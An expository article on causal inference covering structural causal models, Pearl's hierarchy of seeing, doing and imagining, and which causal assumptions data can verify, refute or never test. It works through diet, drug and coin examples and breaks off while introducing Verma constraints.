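# Which assumptions of a causal model can be tested, and how opaque models can still be interpreted

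## Causal models, their assumptions, and what it means to test one

A causal model describes how the parts of a system affect one another, in enough detail to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. An epidemiologist might use one to study whether a diet would lower cholesterol, and a labour economist to study how a training programme affects wages. Building and studying such models is called causal inference. The field goes back to the theory of agricultural experiments in the 1920s. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) notes that statistics journals still carried very few articles on causality as late as the 1990s. The field now has its own journals and conferences, and economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists work on it.

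Observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens, cannot settle causal questions on their own. A doctor may know exactly how often each symptom accompanies each disease and still not know whether relieving the symptom would cure the disease. The laws of probability don't specify how frequencies change when someone intervenes, so that rule has to be assumed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) concludes in *Causal inference in statistics* that every causal claim rests on at least one causal assumption that an observational study cannot test. He contrasts these with ordinary statistical assumptions, such as the prior probabilities in a Bayesian analysis, which matter less as the sample grows. The error from a wrong causal assumption can stay just as large however much data researchers collect.

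### The structural causal model

The most explicit kind of causal model is the structural causal model. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, define it by four parts: background variables, which act as noise and get their values from outside the model; the variables that the model is about; a function that computes each of those variables from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

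One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. X records whether a person follows a diet (1) or not (0), and Z and Y are two health measures, say body mass index and cholesterol, each coded as 0 or 1. The functions are

X = U_X,  Z = X ⊕ U_Z,  Y = X ⊕ U_Y,

where ⊕ means "copy the first value, and flip it if the second is 1". The three noise terms are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. So X is 1 for a fifth of the population, Z copies X with an error rate of 0.4, and Y copies X with an error rate of 0.3. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program: the value on the right produces the value on the left. Solving the third equation for X would be correct algebra, but it would wrongly suggest that cholesterol produces the diet.

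An intervention, written do(X = 1), replaces the function for X with the constant 1 and leaves the other functions and the noise as they were. The value that Y then takes for a given person is a potential outcome. Since the noise can take eight combinations of values, the population contains eight types of people:

| U_X | U_Z | U_Y | X | Z | Y | Y under do(X = 0) | Y under do(X = 1) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
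| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.336 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.144 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.224 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.024 |

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal questions come at three levels, which Yang and Bareinboim label seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing concerns how the system behaves when no one intervenes, such as what fraction of people who follow the diet have Y = 1. The two rows with X = 1 and Y = 1 add up to 0.14, and dieters make up 0.20 of the population, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.14/0.20 = 0.7.

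A question about doing concerns an intervention on everybody. Under do(X = 1), the four types with U_Y = 0 have Y = 1, and their shares also add up to 0.7. Seeing and doing agree for X and Y, but they differ for Z and Y. Y = 1 holds for 41% of people with Z = 1 and 36% of people with Z = 0, because Z and Y both depend on the diet. Setting Z from outside does not change Y, so the share with Y = 1 stays at its population value of 38% whichever value Z is given.

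Questions about imagining are counterfactual: given what happened to a person, what would have happened to the same person otherwise? Every dieter with Y = 1 in the table would have had Y = 0 without the diet. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example of how much a counterfactual effect can differ from the effect of an intervention, the level below. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly; you call heads and lose. Calling heads has the same expected payoff as calling tails, so the average effect of the intervention is zero, but you would have won $10,000 on that flip if you had called tails.

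### What a missing arrow means

A model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function takes it as an input. The example has two arrows, from X to Z and from X to Y. A dashed, double-headed arrow joins two variables whose noise terms are related, for instance because some unmeasured factor influences both. The example has no dashed arrows.

Drawing an arrow assumes little, because it only allows for an influence, and the data can then show how strong it is. Pearl stresses that the assumptions are in the arrows the modeller leaves out. Three variables allow six single arrows and three double-headed ones, and the example draws two of the nine, so it makes seven assumptions. Two are that neither health measure affects the other. Two more are that neither affects diet, which would be false if people took up the diet after learning they had high cholesterol. The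 last three, represented by the missing double-headed arrows, are that no unmeasured factor, such as income, influences both diet and body mass, both diet and cholesterol, or both health measures other than through diet.

The strength of such an assumption depends on the level at which one reads the graph. At the level of seeing, the missing arrow from Z to Y means that among people with the same X, knowing Z does not help to predict Y. At the level of doing, it means that once an experimenter has set X, setting Z as well leaves the frequencies of Y unchanged. At the counterfactual level, it means that no individual's Y would differ if Z did. Yang and Bareinboim prove that the constraints at a higher level always include those at a lower one. A stronger reading lets an analyst answer more questions but is harder to falsify, so Yang and Bareinboim recommend the weakest reading that answers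 the question.

### Identification, and predictions from unknown functions

In practice the analyst has a data set and a graph, but not the functions or the table of eight types, and wants to know a quantity such as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). Identification shows whether the data and graph suffice. By Pearl's definition, assumptions identify a quantity if any two models that satisfy them and generate the same distribution of data also agree on the quantity. The data and the assumptions together then fix one answer, though neither does so alone. Geraldo Bastías (2024), in *Credible causal inference beyond toy models*, points out that researchers would need the assumptions even with infinitely many observations.

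A causal graph can be used to calculate the effect of an intervention from data even when its functions are unspecified. Suppose that Y is some function f of X and its own noise U_Y, and that this noise is independent of X. By the definition of an intervention, the average of Y under do(X = 1) is the average of f(1, U_Y) over the whole population. Among people who happen to have X = 1, the average of Y is also the average of f(1, U_Y), but taken over only those people. Because the noise is independent of X, it has the same distribution among those people as in the whole population, so the two averages are equal. Pearl gives this argument for a chain of three variables, and it also applies to the diet example. An analyst who doesn't know that Y is a noisy copy of X can therefore calculate 0.7 from the records and correctly report it as the result of putting everyone on the diet. A similar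 argument shows from the graph alone that intervening on Z does not affect Y.

The proof assumed that the noise terms are independent, which cannot be checked from the records. Suppose the true third equation were Y = U_X ⊕ U_Y. The diet would then have no effect on cholesterol, and whatever leads people to diet would also affect their cholesterol. Every frequency of X, Z and Y in the records would stay the same, including P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.7, but putting everyone on the diet would leave the share with Y = 1 at 0.38. An analyst using the records would predict a share of 0.7 in either case, and would be right only under the original equation.

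One of the field's failures, according to Cinelli and colleagues, is that many analyses assume, without enough justification, that the researchers measured every relevant confounder (a common cause of treatment and outcome). A sensitivity analysis would at least show how much the conclusion would change if that assumption failed by a given amount.

### Three ways for a model to be opaque

Pearl's proof works without specifying the model's functions. A model's mechanisms can therefore be opaque while its graph remains readable, and in that case the causal meaning comes from the graph. This is an advantage for many purposes, since researchers often have a view about what affects what but rarely know the exact functional form.

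A different kind of opacity arises when the analyst uses machine learning to estimate part of the model. Estimating how an outcome depends on a treatment and fifty background characteristics is a prediction problem, and a learned predictor with thousands of parameters may solve it well even if no one can tell how it works. The causal interpretation still comes from the graph and the identification argument, which require the predictor to be accurate but do not require anyone to understand it.

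The situation is nearly the reverse for a trained neural network, because every equation is known. Each internal unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations before it, and anyone with the network's parameters can work out exactly what would happen if some activation took another value. The network is therefore a fully specified structural causal model, and the effect of changing any unit is identified. Yet people still do not understand the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call the low-level details of such systems "known, but opaque", and describe the aim of interpretability research as finding intelligible algorithms that simplify those details faithfully.

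The usual term "black box" covers both of the last two cases. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020), for example, applies it to any model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but beyond human understanding. The difference matters for testing because someone without access to the internals can only vary the inputs and watch the outputs, while someone with access can intervene on the parts.

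A model can also be easy to understand and still be wrong about the world. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a paper on networks that route their predictions through concepts people can name, defines a model as causally opaque to a user who cannot understand the causal structure of its decision-making. It then describes a model that is transparent in this sense, because anyone can follow its graph of concepts, but that connects two concepts that are independent in the world. Testing whether someone understands a model is therefore different from testing whether the model is right about its subject.

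### The same assumptions in two languages

Statisticians and economists often state causal assumptions without a graph. The potential-outcome tradition began with Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974. In this tradition, each person has one outcome with the treatment, Y(1), and one without it, Y(0), but only one of the two ever occurs. Researchers take these outcomes as given and make assumptions about them directly, rather than deriving them from functions as in a structural model.

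Wang and colleagues compare the languages using the example of a job-training programme. A is enrolment, Y is later employment, and L is education and motivation, which may influence both. Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among people with the same L, enrolment is unrelated to how each person would fare with or without the programme. In a graph, the corresponding assumption is that controlling for L blocks every non-causal route between A and Y. If some people at each value of L enrol and others do not, both assumptions justify averaging the employment rates of enrolled people at each value of L, weighted by how common that value is in the whole population.

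Other assumptions concern an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment and is supposed to reach the outcome in no other way. An economist might use living near a college as an instrument for attending one. Cinelli and colleagues set out the translations, which look like this with Z as the instrument:

| Assumption | Potential outcomes | Structural equations | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Given L, A is independent of Y(0) and Y(1) | The noise terms of L, A and Y are independent | No hidden common cause of A and Y |
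| Exclusion (Z acts only through A) | Y(a, z) is the same for every z | Z is not an input to the function for Y | No arrow from Z to Y |
| Monotonicity (Z discourages nobody) | A(1) ≥ A(0) for every person | The function for A never decreases in Z | No traditional symbol; some authors now put a plus sign on the arrow |

Researchers long disputed whether the two traditions are fully equivalent. Ibeling and Icard (2023) settle the formal part in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*. They show that a structural model can reproduce a set of potential outcomes exactly when that set can be extended to cover every possible intervention while obeying two rules, composition and reversibility. Under composition, forcing a variable to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else. Reversibility limits feedback by requiring that if setting Z to z makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes Z equal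 z, then Y equals y without either intervention. Potential outcomes in general need not obey these rules, so the potential outcomes framework is more general. Few applied researchers will encounter the difference, and for most questions about testing, the two frameworks can be used interchangeably.

### Four relations between data and an assumption

Asking whether an assumption is "testable" combines several questions. Data can verify some claims. A claim is statistically verifiable if there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that accepts it with near certainty as the sample grows if it is true, and has only a small, fixed chance of accepting it if it is false. "Y = 1 is more common among dieters than among others" meets this standard with ordinary records. "Putting people on the diet raises the share with Y = 1" meets it with a randomised trial, and Pearl holds that no causal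 assumption can be verified without experimental control, even in principle. Claims of exact equality, such as "Z and Y are completely unrelated", do not meet it, because a sample of any size could miss a weak enough relation.

Data can refute many assumptions but cannot confirm them. *Extending Economic Models with Testable Assumptions* (Liao, 2025) uses a definition that goes back to Trevor Breusch, under which an assumption is refutable if at least one possible distribution of the data could not have come from any structure that satisfies it. Suppose a researcher assumes that the diet never moves anyone from Y = 1 to Y = 0. Then Y = 1 would be at least as common with the diet as without it, so a trial that found it rarer would refute the assumption. In the running example, a trial would find Y = 1 in 70% of people on the diet and 30% of people not on it. This result would not refute the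 assumption, even though the assumption is false, because the diet moves the 30% of people with U_Y = 1 from Y = 1 to Y = 0.

*A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution* (2026) studies such assumptions about which combinations of potential outcomes occur in a population. For a broad class of them, it derives conditions that the data meet exactly when at least one distribution of potential outcomes fits both the data and the assumption. Even the best possible test can therefore show only that an assumption could be true, not that it is. When several assumptions are tested together, a rejection may also not show which one is false. The paper's main example combines exclusion, monotonicity and independence of the instrument. Two earlier teams had rejected that combination using data on college attendance and wages, but their results did not show which of the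 three assumptions was at fault.

Sometimes data can test an assumption only if we make another one. In the running example, Z and Y are unrelated among people with the same X. This does not prove that there is no arrow from Z to Y, since the effects of an arrow and a hidden common cause could cancel exactly. An analyst who also assumes faithfulness, which rules out such cancellations, may conclude that there is no arrow, but that conclusion is only as secure as faithfulness. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) calls assumptions about potential outcomes inherently untestable from observational data alone, but also proposes a statistical test for unmeasured confounding. Both can be right only if the test relies on more than the observational data. The paper rightly takes a nonsignificant result to suggest only that unconfoundedness "may hold".

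Some assumptions can't be tested with any data. In the running example, a single noise term determines how a person's Y responds to both values of X, so 70% of people would have Y = 1 with the diet and Y = 0 without it. If each person instead has two independent noise terms, one for each value of X and each equal to 1 with probability 0.3, that share falls to 49%. Both versions of the model give the same observational frequencies and the same results in every ordinary trial.

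Cross-world assumptions link a person's outcomes in two situations that cannot both occur, and a modeller can make many of them without noticing. Wang and colleagues count them for a binary covariate, treatment and outcome. Describing every possible pattern of potential outcomes takes 127 numbers. Assuming unconfoundedness reduces these to 123, while assuming that all the noise terms are independent reduces them to 19. None of the 104 additional constraints is needed to estimate the average effect of the treatment, and most would remain untestable even if researchers randomised the treatment.

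What falls in this last group depends partly on what experimenters can do. Yang and Bareinboim describe trials that record which treatment a person would have chosen before assigning one at random. Experimenters can use these trials to estimate some counterfactual quantities that they cannot estimate from a standard trial, such as how people who would have chosen one treatment respond to the other. They still cannot estimate others, such as the joint distribution of one person's outcomes with and without the same treatment.

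## What no amount of data can verify

In the diet example, one kind of rival model matched every record but gave a different answer about putting everyone on the diet, and another kind matched every ordinary trial but gave a different answer about individuals. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that nearly every causal model has rivals of both kinds, a result it calls the causal hierarchy theorem.

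According to the theorem, almost no structural causal model has a collapse between levels. For a given model, doing collapses to seeing if every model with the same observational frequencies also gives the same answers about interventions. Correlations would then settle every question about effects. Imagining collapses to doing if every model with the same experimental results gives the same counterfactual answers. "Almost no" means that a model drawn at random, from any smooth distribution over the models with a given set of variables, has zero probability of having either kind of collapse.

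### From seeing to doing

Observational records never determine the effects of all interventions, even in exceptional models. For any model, the proof constructs a rival that produces the same records but differs in the effects of some intervention. If some variable in the true model affects another, the rival has a single hidden factor that sets all the variables at once, producing each combination of values as often as it appears in the records. The rival has no arrows between the variables, so intervening on one never changes another.

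If no variable in the true model affects another, the rival must include an effect that the records don't show. Suppose that one fair coin decides whether a person takes a treatment and another decides whether they recover, so the treatment does nothing. In the rival, each person takes the treatment if their two coins match and recovers if the first coin lands heads. People whose first coin lands tails and second lands heads would also recover if treated, but they never take the treatment on their own because their coins don't match. Both models produce records with two unrelated fifty-fifty variables, but in the rival, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

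A medical example in the same work shows how far apart the answers can be. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with hypertension, a symptom that in this population occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. The records show 74% survival among treated patients and 32% among untreated ones, although treating everyone would be worse than treating no one. Two other models would produce exactly the same records of treatment and survival:

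| Model | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors select resistant patients (the true model) | 25% | 40% |
| A hidden factor sets both treatment and survival, and the drug does nothing | 44% | 44% |
| Patients take the drug at random, and it affects survival | 74% | 32% |

Observational records can leave out a large amount of information about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) examines a family of models in which a description of all the observational answers can stay the same length however many variables there are, while a description of the interventional answers grows with the square of the number of variables. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats a case without probabilities, in which models match on the whole history of a single system but still give different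 results for an intervention.

### Verifiable claims as open sets

Finite samples create a separate obstacle, even for claims that are only about observed frequencies. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) defines statistical verifiability exactly. A claim is verifiable if, for every error rate α above zero, there is a series of tests that accepts the claim with probability at most α at each sample size if it is false, and with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows if it is true. A test that does not accept the claim merely suspends judgement. The standard is lenient, since it does not require anyone to know in advance how large a sample will be enough.

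Genin and Kelly proved that, under mild technical conditions, the verifiable claims are exactly the open sets of the weak topology. In this topology, two distributions are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to events. A claim corresponds to the set of distributions that make it true, and the set is open if, for each distribution in it, all sufficiently close distributions are also in it.

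A coin's possible distributions form a line from 0% to 100%, where each point is a chance of heads. "The coin is biased" covers every point except 50%. Each of these points has a range around it that contains only biased coins. For a coin with a 51% chance of heads, the range from 50.5% to 51.5% is one example. "The coin is fair" covers only the 50% point, and any range around that point includes biased coins.

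The proof supplies a test for any claim that, when true, stays true under small enough changes in the probabilities. For the claim that heads is more likely than tails, the test accepts only if the share of heads in n flips exceeds one half by more than √(ln(π²n²/6α)/2n). With α = 0.05, the threshold is 75.2% for 100 flips, 53.3% for 10,000 and 50.4% for a million. A coin with a 51% chance of heads will almost certainly miss the threshold at 10,000 flips and almost certainly pass it at a million. Because the margin shrinks towards zero as n grows, a coin with any bias towards heads will eventually pass.

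No such test exists for fairness. Even a coin with a 50.0001% chance of heads is not fair, and for any given number of flips, some biased coin is close enough to fair that it produces each result with almost the same probability as a fair coin. A test that accepted a fair coin as fair with high probability would accept that biased coin almost as often, and so would exceed its error limit.

### Why a missing arrow can only survive tests

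Data can verify that two variables are related but not that they are unrelated, because independence is an exact equality and data can't rule out a tiny difference. Suppose a model omits the arrow from body mass to high cholesterol, but among people with the same diet, body mass shifts the chance of high cholesterol by a hundredth of a percentage point. A million records would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

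A trial has the same limit. An experimenter who sets body mass and sees no change in cholesterol has failed to refute the missing arrow, but has not verified that the effect is exactly zero. Genin and Kelly also define a weaker standard, limiting verification, which requires a method to settle on the truth eventually but allows any chance of error before then. An analyst who assumes independence until the data refute it can meet this standard, though without ever knowing that the sample is large enough.

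Assumptions that let us infer effects from records are harder to test. If an assumption is strong enough to determine the answer to every question about interventions from the records, then any model that satisfies it has a rival that produces exactly the same records but gives a different answer about some intervention. The rival must violate the assumption, because otherwise the assumption would not have determined the answer. Any test based on the records accepts the assumption equally often under both models, so a test that is reliable under one is unreliable under the other.

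### Two models that every experiment leaves standing

Experiments rule out many rival causal models, but not all. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) ask what a researcher could verify if they could draw a fresh sample from every conceivable experiment at each step. Their central example has a treatment that nobody takes unless an experimenter gives it to them, and two models of how people respond. The number ε can be anything between 0 and ½.

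| Type of person | Outcome with treatment | Outcome without treatment | Share in model A | Share in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | Recovers | Recovers | ½ | ½ − ε |
| Helped | Recovers | Does not recover | 0 | ε |
| Never recovers | Does not recover | Does not recover | ½ | ½ − ε |
| Harmed | Does not recover | Recovers | 0 | ε |

In both models, half of people recover if everyone is treated, and half recover if no one is. The models also match under passive observation, where nobody takes the treatment and half recover. Yet the treatment makes no difference to anyone in model A, while in model B with ε = 0.2 it changes the outcome for 40% of people, helping half of them and harming the other half.

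The share of people whom a treatment helps, meaning those who would recover with it but not without it, is called the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). The PNS is 0 in model A and ε in model B.

### How closely data can bound the share helped

Data still limit the PNS. Write p₁ for the recovery rate when everyone gets the treatment and p₀ for the rate when no one does. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the best possible bounds from a trial alone:

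max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The upper bound holds because everyone whom the treatment helps must recover with it and fail to recover without it. For the lower bound, note that p₁ − p₀ equals the share helped minus the share harmed, so the share helped is at least that difference. Tian and Pearl also derive tighter bounds for researchers who have both a trial and records of what people did on their own. Applied to the examples so far, with Y = 1 as the outcome in the diet model and survival as the outcome for the drug, the formulas give:

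| Example | p₁ | p₀ | PNS from a trial | PNS from a trial and records | Actual PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 in A, ε in B |
| Diet | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.70, or 0.49 with separate noise terms |
| Hospital drug | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.042 to 0.152 | 0.075 |

The records add nothing in the diet example, where no hidden factor influences both variables, but they add a lot for the drug. When doctors chose whom to treat, 44.2% of patients survived, but only 40% would have survived if no one had been treated. The drug must therefore save at least 4.2% of the population, even though giving it to everyone would increase deaths.

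Every patient whom the drug would harm either took it and died or went without it and survived. Those two groups make up 30.2% of the records, so the drug would harm at most 30.2% of patients. The share it would help is 15 percentage points lower, so its upper bound is 15.2%.

An assumption can narrow the range to a single number. If we assume monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never harms anyone, the PNS equals p₁ − p₀. The trial of the hospital drug refutes this assumption because p₁ is below p₀. Monotonicity is also false for the diet, but there it passes even the sharpest test that Tian and Pearl derive from trials and records together, and assuming it gives a PNS of 0.40 instead of 0.70.

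### From doing to imagining

Ibeling and Icard generalise from models A and B. If both outcomes occur among people who do not take a treatment on their own, and both would also occur if those people were treated, a modeller can change how the outcomes pair up within individuals while keeping every experimental frequency fixed. For example, to get from model A to model B, the modeller takes equal small shares of people who always recover and people who never do, and swaps their outcomes under treatment. The treatment then harms the first group and helps the second.

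Experiments can therefore answer every counterfactual question only if at least one of these outcomes has a frequency of exactly zero in that group. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a variable that always copies another, as a light would follow its switch if it never failed. An experiment would then settle every counterfactual about the light. But a million successful trials cannot verify that the failure rate is zero rather than one in a billion.

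Ibeling and Icard's topological hierarchy theorem states this in general. The experimental results that would settle every counterfactual question form a meager set, roughly one too thin to contain any open region. Verifiable claims are open sets at the level of experiments too, so no experiment could verify that a system's results belong to that meager set. As a corollary, even experiments cannot verify any hypothesis that would license arbitrary counterfactual inferences from observational and experimental data. Knowing the time order of the variables does not change this.

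The two hierarchy theorems thus complement each other on the step from doing to imagining, where collapse is possible. Bareinboim and colleagues show that it has probability zero, and Ibeling and Icard show that no one could verify it. Both papers prove that collapse never happens on the step from seeing to doing.

The corollary covers only assumptions that would settle arbitrary counterfactual questions, meaning all of them. Data cannot verify such an assumption, but they can verify some particular counterfactual claims, such as the claim that the hospital drug saves more than 4% of patients.

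### Buying identification with a restriction

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. The proofs draw their rival models from the set of all structural causal models, so a researcher who excludes enough of that set can make identification possible. The best-known such restriction is to linear non-Gaussian models, in which every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an independent noise term that does not follow a bell curve.

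In linear models with bell-curve noise, "X affects Y" and "Y affects X" can produce exactly the same data. With other kinds of noise, the data can reveal the direction. Suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = X + E, where E is a separate fair draw from the same two values. The model requires the noise to be independent of the cause, and E is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, so if Y were the cause, the noise would be X − Y/2. This is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Data can verify that it depends on Y, so the reversed model fails.

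Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that observational data identify the whole causal structure in this class if there are no hidden common causes. *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* (Genin, 2021) describes a stronger result from 2020, that the direction of an arrow is decidable. This means that a method can converge on the right direction while keeping its chance of giving a wrong one below any chosen limit at every sample size, because it gives no answer until the signal is clear. No one can say in advance how many observations that will take. The absence of an arrow still cannot be verified, because however large the sample, an arrow could be too weak to detect.

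Genin then examined the case where hidden common causes are possible. Here "direction" means which of two variables causes the other, and faithfulness is the assumption that no effects happen to cancel.

| | No hidden common causes | Hidden common causes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness assumed | Direction decidable | Direction decidable only in the limit |
| Faithfulness not assumed | Direction decidable | Direction not identified |

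"Only in the limit" means that some methods eventually find the right direction, but none can guarantee a limit on its chance of error with a finite amount of data. The proof starts with a model in which X affects Y with no hidden cause, then approximates its data ever more closely with faithful models in which Y affects X and two hidden factors influence both. As with the fair coin, any method that strongly favours the right answer for the original model must also strongly favour that answer for a close enough neighbour, where it is wrong.

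Knowing the direction of an effect is not enough to determine its size. Suppose a hidden factor L influences both variables, with X = L + N and Y = X + L + M, where N and M are noise. Raising X by 1 then raises Y by 1. The equations X = N + L and Y = 2X − N + M produce the same data if N is the hidden common cause and L is noise, but now the effect is 2. Tramontano, Kivva and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* that one proxy for the hidden factor, or one instrument, is enough to identify the causal effects in the linear non-Gaussian settings they study. Their method uses features of a distribution's shape, such as skewness, that are zero for a bell curve.

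Data can verify only some of the conditions for belonging to the class. They can verify departures from a bell curve, and they can refute linearity with independent noise, because a data set may fit neither causal direction. Genin shows that within the faithful linear non-Gaussian class, with a cap on the size of the effects, data can verify that a hidden common cause is needed but can only refute the claim that none is. So even after granting the rest of the class's assumptions, a researcher can never verify that no hidden common cause is needed, which is the condition that makes direction decidable.

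Genin suggests, among other repairs, requiring that no noise term contain a bell-curve component, meaning an independent bell-curve variable added to something else. A slightly stronger version, which applies to every weighted sum of the noise terms, restores decidability when hidden common causes are possible. This condition is harder to check than the original one. Adding a tiny bell-curve error to a noise term violates it, while cutting off a bell curve's most extreme values removes the bell-curve component. Either change can be too small to detect in a given sample, so a test with a bounded error rate can neither verify nor refute the condition.

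Some models outside the class would still produce exactly the same data. In the numerical example, a hidden coin could set X and also affect Y directly, with no arrow between X and Y.

### Unverifiable assumptions can have support

No one can verify that a coin is exactly fair, even after a million flips with 500,000 heads. But those flips are strong evidence that the chance of heads is between 49.8% and 50.2%, so we can verify that the coin is approximately fair. Similarly, for many missing arrows, we can verify that any effect is small, though not that it is exactly zero. A large trial can verify that setting body mass changes the share of people with high cholesterol by less than one percentage point, which may be all a doctor needs to know.

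Weakening a claim to an approximate one does not make it verifiable if a rival model that violates the weaker claim fits the data exactly. In the example of models A and B, "the treatment helps at most 1% of people" is no more verifiable than "the treatment helps no one", because model B with ε = 0.2 matches every experiment. For the same reason, we cannot verify from records of diet and cholesterol alone that hidden common causes have only a small influence.

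Support for such assumptions has to come from knowledge of how the system works or how the data were produced. If a lottery decided who went on the diet, income could hardly have influenced who did. If researchers recorded the diet years before they measured cholesterol, the later cholesterol level cannot have caused the diet.

Ibeling and Icard contrast this kind of background knowledge with another common defence of an assumption, that it excludes only a negligible set of models. Researchers defend faithfulness this way, since exact cancellations have probability zero under any smooth distribution over a graph's parameters. Ibeling and Icard think it reasonable to ask for more justification, because a set can be small in different senses. The same defence also counts against the hope that trials will settle all counterfactuals, since the models in which they do are negligible in the same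 sense.

Passing a test supports an assumption to the extent that the assumption would probably have failed the test if it were false. A trial is therefore a weak test of monotonicity, because it can detect harm only when the treatment harms more people than it helps.

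## Testing a causal graph with observational data

Researchers can use observational data to refute a causal graph, although such data cannot show what an intervention would do. A graph with enough missing arrows implies that some variables are unrelated among people who have the same values of certain other variables. If researchers find a relation where the graph implies none, at least one of the graph's assumptions is false.

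### Reading independencies off a graph

A rule called d-separation gives these implications. To find out whether a graph implies that two variables are independent given some set of other variables:

1. List every path between the two variables, meaning every chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point.
2. Look at each variable along the path. It is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it, as in → C ←. A double-headed arrow, which stands for a hidden common cause, points into both of its ends.
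3. The set blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on that path. A collider also blocks the path, unless the set contains the collider itself or something it affects.
4. If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated, and they are independent given the set in any distribution the graph can generate.

Conditioning on a common cause, or on an intermediate variable in a causal chain, removes the association that passes through it, but conditioning on a collider (a common effect of two variables) creates an association between its causes. Suppose a flat battery and an empty tank are the only reasons a car fails to start, and the two faults are unrelated. Among cars that fail to start, the faults are related, because a car with fuel must have a flat battery.

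In the diet example the graph is Z ← X → Y: diet (X) affects both body mass (Z) and cholesterol (Y). The only path between Z and Y runs through X, which is not a collider, so conditioning on X blocks it. The graph therefore implies one independence, between Z and Y among people with the same X. The shares of the population bear this out:

| Group | Z = 1 | Y = 1 | Product of the two | Both Z = 1 and Y = 1 |
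|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.1672 | 0.18 |
| X = 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| X = 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the whole population, Z = 1 and Y = 1 occur together more often than they would if Z and Y were unrelated. Within each diet group, this excess disappears.

This test checks only some of the graph's seven missing arrows. An arrow between Z and Y, or a hidden common cause of the two, would normally make them related within the diet groups. A hidden common cause of X and Y would not, because X is not a collider on the path it adds, Z ← X ↔ Y, so conditioning on X blocks that path too. But an analyst who uses the records to predict how the diet would affect cholesterol has to assume that X and Y have no hidden common cause.

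### Graphs that no observational test can separate

Suppose instead that high cholesterol leads people to diet, and that the diet then changes their body mass. The graph is then the chain Y → X → Z, and conditioning on X again blocks the only path between Z and Y. The chain reproduces every frequency in the records if 38% of people have Y = 1, 36.8% of those people and 9.7% of the rest take up the diet, and Z copies X with the same error rate as before. Under this model, putting everyone on the diet would leave the share with Y = 1 at 38%, whereas the original model gives 70%.

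Graphs that imply the same independencies are equivalent. Without hidden variables, two graphs are equivalent when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unjoined variables, a standard result that Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) use in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. The diet records can therefore rule out Z → X ← Y, which implies that Z and Y are unrelated in the whole population. They cannot distinguish between Z ← X → Y, Y → X → Z and Z → X → Y. An experiment on X could distinguish some of these.

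A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independencies at all. By the rules of probability, any distribution of three variables satisfies

P(x, z, y) = P(x) P(z | x) P(y | x, z),

and a graph with the arrows X → Z, X → Y and Z → Y requires nothing more than this. No records of the three variables could refute it. The same holds for the five other ways of ordering the variables and drawing every arrow from earlier to later ones. Adding arrows out of caution makes a graph more likely to be true, but leaves less of it to test.

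### Constraints that survive hidden variables

Hidden variables remove many testable independencies, because an analyst cannot condition on something nobody measured. A graph with hidden variables can still imply a subtler kind of constraint, called a Verma constraint after the computer scientist Thomas Verma.

In the graph A → B → C → D, a hidden variable U also affects both B and D. For example, A could be whether cigarettes are expensive where a person lives, B whether the person smokes, C whether they have tar in their lungs, D whether they develop lung disease, and U a predisposition that influences both smoking and disease. The graph has no arrow from A to D, so the price of cigarettes affects disease only through smoking.

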